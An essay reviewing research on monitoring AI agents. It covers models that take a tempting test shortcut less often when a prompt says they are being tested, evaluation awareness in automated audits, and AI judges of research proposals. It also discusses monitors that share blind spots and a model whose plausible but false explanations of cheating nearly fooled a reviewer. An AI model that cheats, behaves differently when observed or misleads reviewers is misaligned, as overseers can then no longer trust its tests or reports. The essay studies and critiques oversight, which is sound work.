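Whether or not an AI agent fears being misread, a monitor can misread it. An agent that deletes 400 files looks destructive if the log leaves out an earlier conversation in which the user asked for a clean-up. If the monitor stops the agent, the user's work suffers. After several false alarms, the user may look for an agent without a monitor. The resistance that Schlund and Zitek found in monitored people could therefore reappear among people whose agents are monitored.

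The effect of monitoring on cheating seems to carry over to AI systems at least in part, because one recent model cheats less when its prompt mentions a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task built to offer a tempting shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

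This was a couple of days' work in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also did not identify who would look at the results, so the experiment can't show whether a human or an automated checker deters the model more. Even if the result holds for this model, it may not hold for the next version, whereas 2021 experiments on people probably still describe people reasonably well. Only four days earlier, peralice had described this sensitivity to being tested as something current models lacked.

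Testing a model also has a different purpose from a tax audit. An audit succeeds if people declare their income because they expect a check. A developer tests a model to predict how it will behave elsewhere, so the tests are misleading if the model behaves well only during them. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, calls for consistent behaviour "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

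cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines how far a recent Claude model is from that goal. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema found little or no information in Anthropic's report about how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

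It is unknown whether monitoring has anything like a chilling effect on AI agents. A monitored agent might refuse to delete files that the user wants gone, or ask permission at every step. Developers could test this by giving agents the same harmless tasks with and without a mention of monitoring and comparing how often they refuse. Monitoring can certainly have a chilling effect on users. An employee who knows that software scans everything she types to a coding agent may stop asking it about her contract or her health. The evidence from Wikipedia and Google searches is about people like her.

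### Human researchers, an AI auditor or nobody

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) tested whether the kind of watcher named in a prompt changes what models write. In each of 100 debates on whether AI has consciousness, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exchanged messages for ten rounds. All four agents in a debate received the same prompt, which included one of five notices about observation. Each notice appeared in 20 debates.

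| Notice in the prompt | Change in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers observe, record and evaluate you | +24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without naming the university researchers | +24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system observes, records and evaluates you, and no humans do | +22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody observes you | +20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but do not monitor you | +17.7% | 1,239 |

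Word variety here is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The researchers measured how much the ratio changed between the first round and the last.

The differences across the five notices were statistically significant (p = 0.031). After correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference was between debates that researchers were said to evaluate and debates that researchers were said only to watch (d = 1.05). The difference between being observed and not being observed was not significant after this correction. Only the audience notice affected message length, making messages about 3% longer.

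The AI auditor's result did not differ significantly from any other. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo nevertheless interpret its middle position as evidence that models respond more strongly to human evaluators than to automated ones. Their data are too imprecise for that. The published averages and spreads give these approximate intervals:

- Human researchers minus AI auditor: 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 8.
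- AI auditor minus nobody: 1.6 points, with an interval from −4 to 7.

The auditor could have had the same effect as the human researchers, or none. A follow-up would need about 120 debates for each notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.7 points, but Covas and Hidalgo Toledo suggest 40 to 50.

It is also not entirely clear what the agents in the auditor condition read. The methods section describes an AI auditor that monitors them, but an earlier passage describes what appears to be the same condition differently, as an unobserved setting. The other four conditions were run twice, and the averages matched to a tenth of a point in three of them and differed by half a point in the fourth. With 20 debates per condition, independent runs would usually differ by a point or two, so the close match needs an explanation before the second run can count as confirmation.

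A shift in a model's output is not evidence that the model feels watched. Text about researchers and evaluation tends to be formal, so a prompt that mentions them may make formal writing more likely, much as mentioning a small child makes short words more likely. Despite their paper's title, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo say they are not claiming that models are aware of anything. They leave open whether the shift comes from the training text, later training on human ratings, or something else.

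The experiment also measured style, whereas oversight is mostly concerned with conduct. A more varied vocabulary doesn't help a regulator predict whether a model will fake a test result. On a close reading, the researchers found the same philosophical positions at the same depth under every notice, with more numbered points and headings when the agents were told they were being observed.

### How well models judge

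The public would have reason to trust an AI overseer if somebody other than its developer had shown that it catches most serious misbehaviour without overwhelming reviewers with false alarms. General skill isn't enough, since Bavaresco (2025) found that language models were reliable evaluators on some tasks but varied a great deal overall. Their reliability depended partly on whether a person or a model had written the text, which matters for overseers that mainly read what models write. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, similarly compares AI with medicine, where regulators test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient.

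A person can confirm whether an agent faked a test, but other judgements can't be checked this way. For example, if AI systems start to do much of the research on making AI safe, someone or something will have to decide which of their plans are worth pursuing, perhaps long before anyone can tell whether the plans work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals to answer 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one at least two points above the other, and a model has to pick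 the one the researcher preferred.

To set a human benchmark, Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from the researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and checked whether those scores favoured the same proposal. They did 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

| | Agreement with the expert labels | Correct out of 92 |
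|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimated) | 77% | about 71 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 60% | about 55 |
| Guessing | 50% | 46 |

The other models scored as low as about 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points, so almost none of the models' scores can be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of agents, according to Baig and colleagues.

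Some of the models' errors would be worrying in an overseer. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

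The 77% figure also overstates how well experts would do on ordinary proposals. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence. Agreement reached 68% among confident judgements after discussion, and rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in scores. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the experts' labels could also be wrong. The study is good evidence that models miss preferences experts share, but only weak evidence that experts can tell which research will succeed.

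Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to what happens when several models check the same work. Suppose two monitors read the same 1,000 harmful runs and each misses 100. About ten runs get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 100 do if the monitors are copies of one model and the same tricks fool both. AINews reports that OpenAI has used its own GPT-5.4 to monitor its agents, so an outside tester would want to know whether the monitor and the agents share blind spots.

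The experiments on legitimacy don't show how the public would regard an AI overseer. Waldman and Martin described a hired professional as the overseer, and Starke and Lünich described politicians with the final say over an algorithm. Researchers could repeat either experiment with a second program in the human role. People might see no improvement, since many object to leaving decisions to software. But the word "auditor" alone might reassure them, and an AI overseer could then gain perceived legitimacy without catching any problems.

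### A person who answers for the result

If an agent empties a customer's account and the monitor misses it, the customer can't sue the monitor or ask it for an explanation. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that governance should identify and hold accountable the people who train, configure and deploy models. The customer would then have a named person who owes her an explanation. If that person could lose their job when oversight fails, they would also have a reason to demand a better monitor, or to delay a release until there is one.

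The main objection is that people can't check at this scale. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on some high-stakes tasks. It therefore wants research on scalable oversight, meaning ways to reward the behaviour developers intend when people can't efficiently judge it themselves. A manager who signs off ten million logs she has not read may only be there to take the blame. Her signature could also make the system look better supervised than it is, which was Green's complaint about human oversight in government.

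However, she can take responsibility for the monitor without reading every log if she tests it. Suppose the monitor clears ten million runs and her reviewers read a random sample of 3,000, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. If they find no serious problem, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 (3 / 3,000) of the cleared runs contain one. That could still be almost 10,000 runs. The sample would expose a monitor that often misses serious problems, but would reveal very little about rare disasters.

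An overseer could test a monitor by giving it logs of known misbehaviour and counting how many it flags. The ways OpenAI says it evaluates its own monitoring include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic. Tests on past incidents and simulated attacks cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already seen or imagined.

The people who read the samples also need time to read them carefully. When Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat very little across a wider set of tasks, peralice skimmed the attempts that automated graders had marked as cheating. The model's explanations sounded so reasonable that the graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code, so the graders had been right and peralice had almost overruled them by reading too quickly.

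The reviewer is therefore often the wrong person to hold responsible. Someone more senior decides what agents may do before a human reviews their work, how many logs reviewers read, and how long they get for each. An executive who lets agents move customers' money without finding out what the monitor misses can fairly be held responsible for that decision, even if nobody could have read all the logs.
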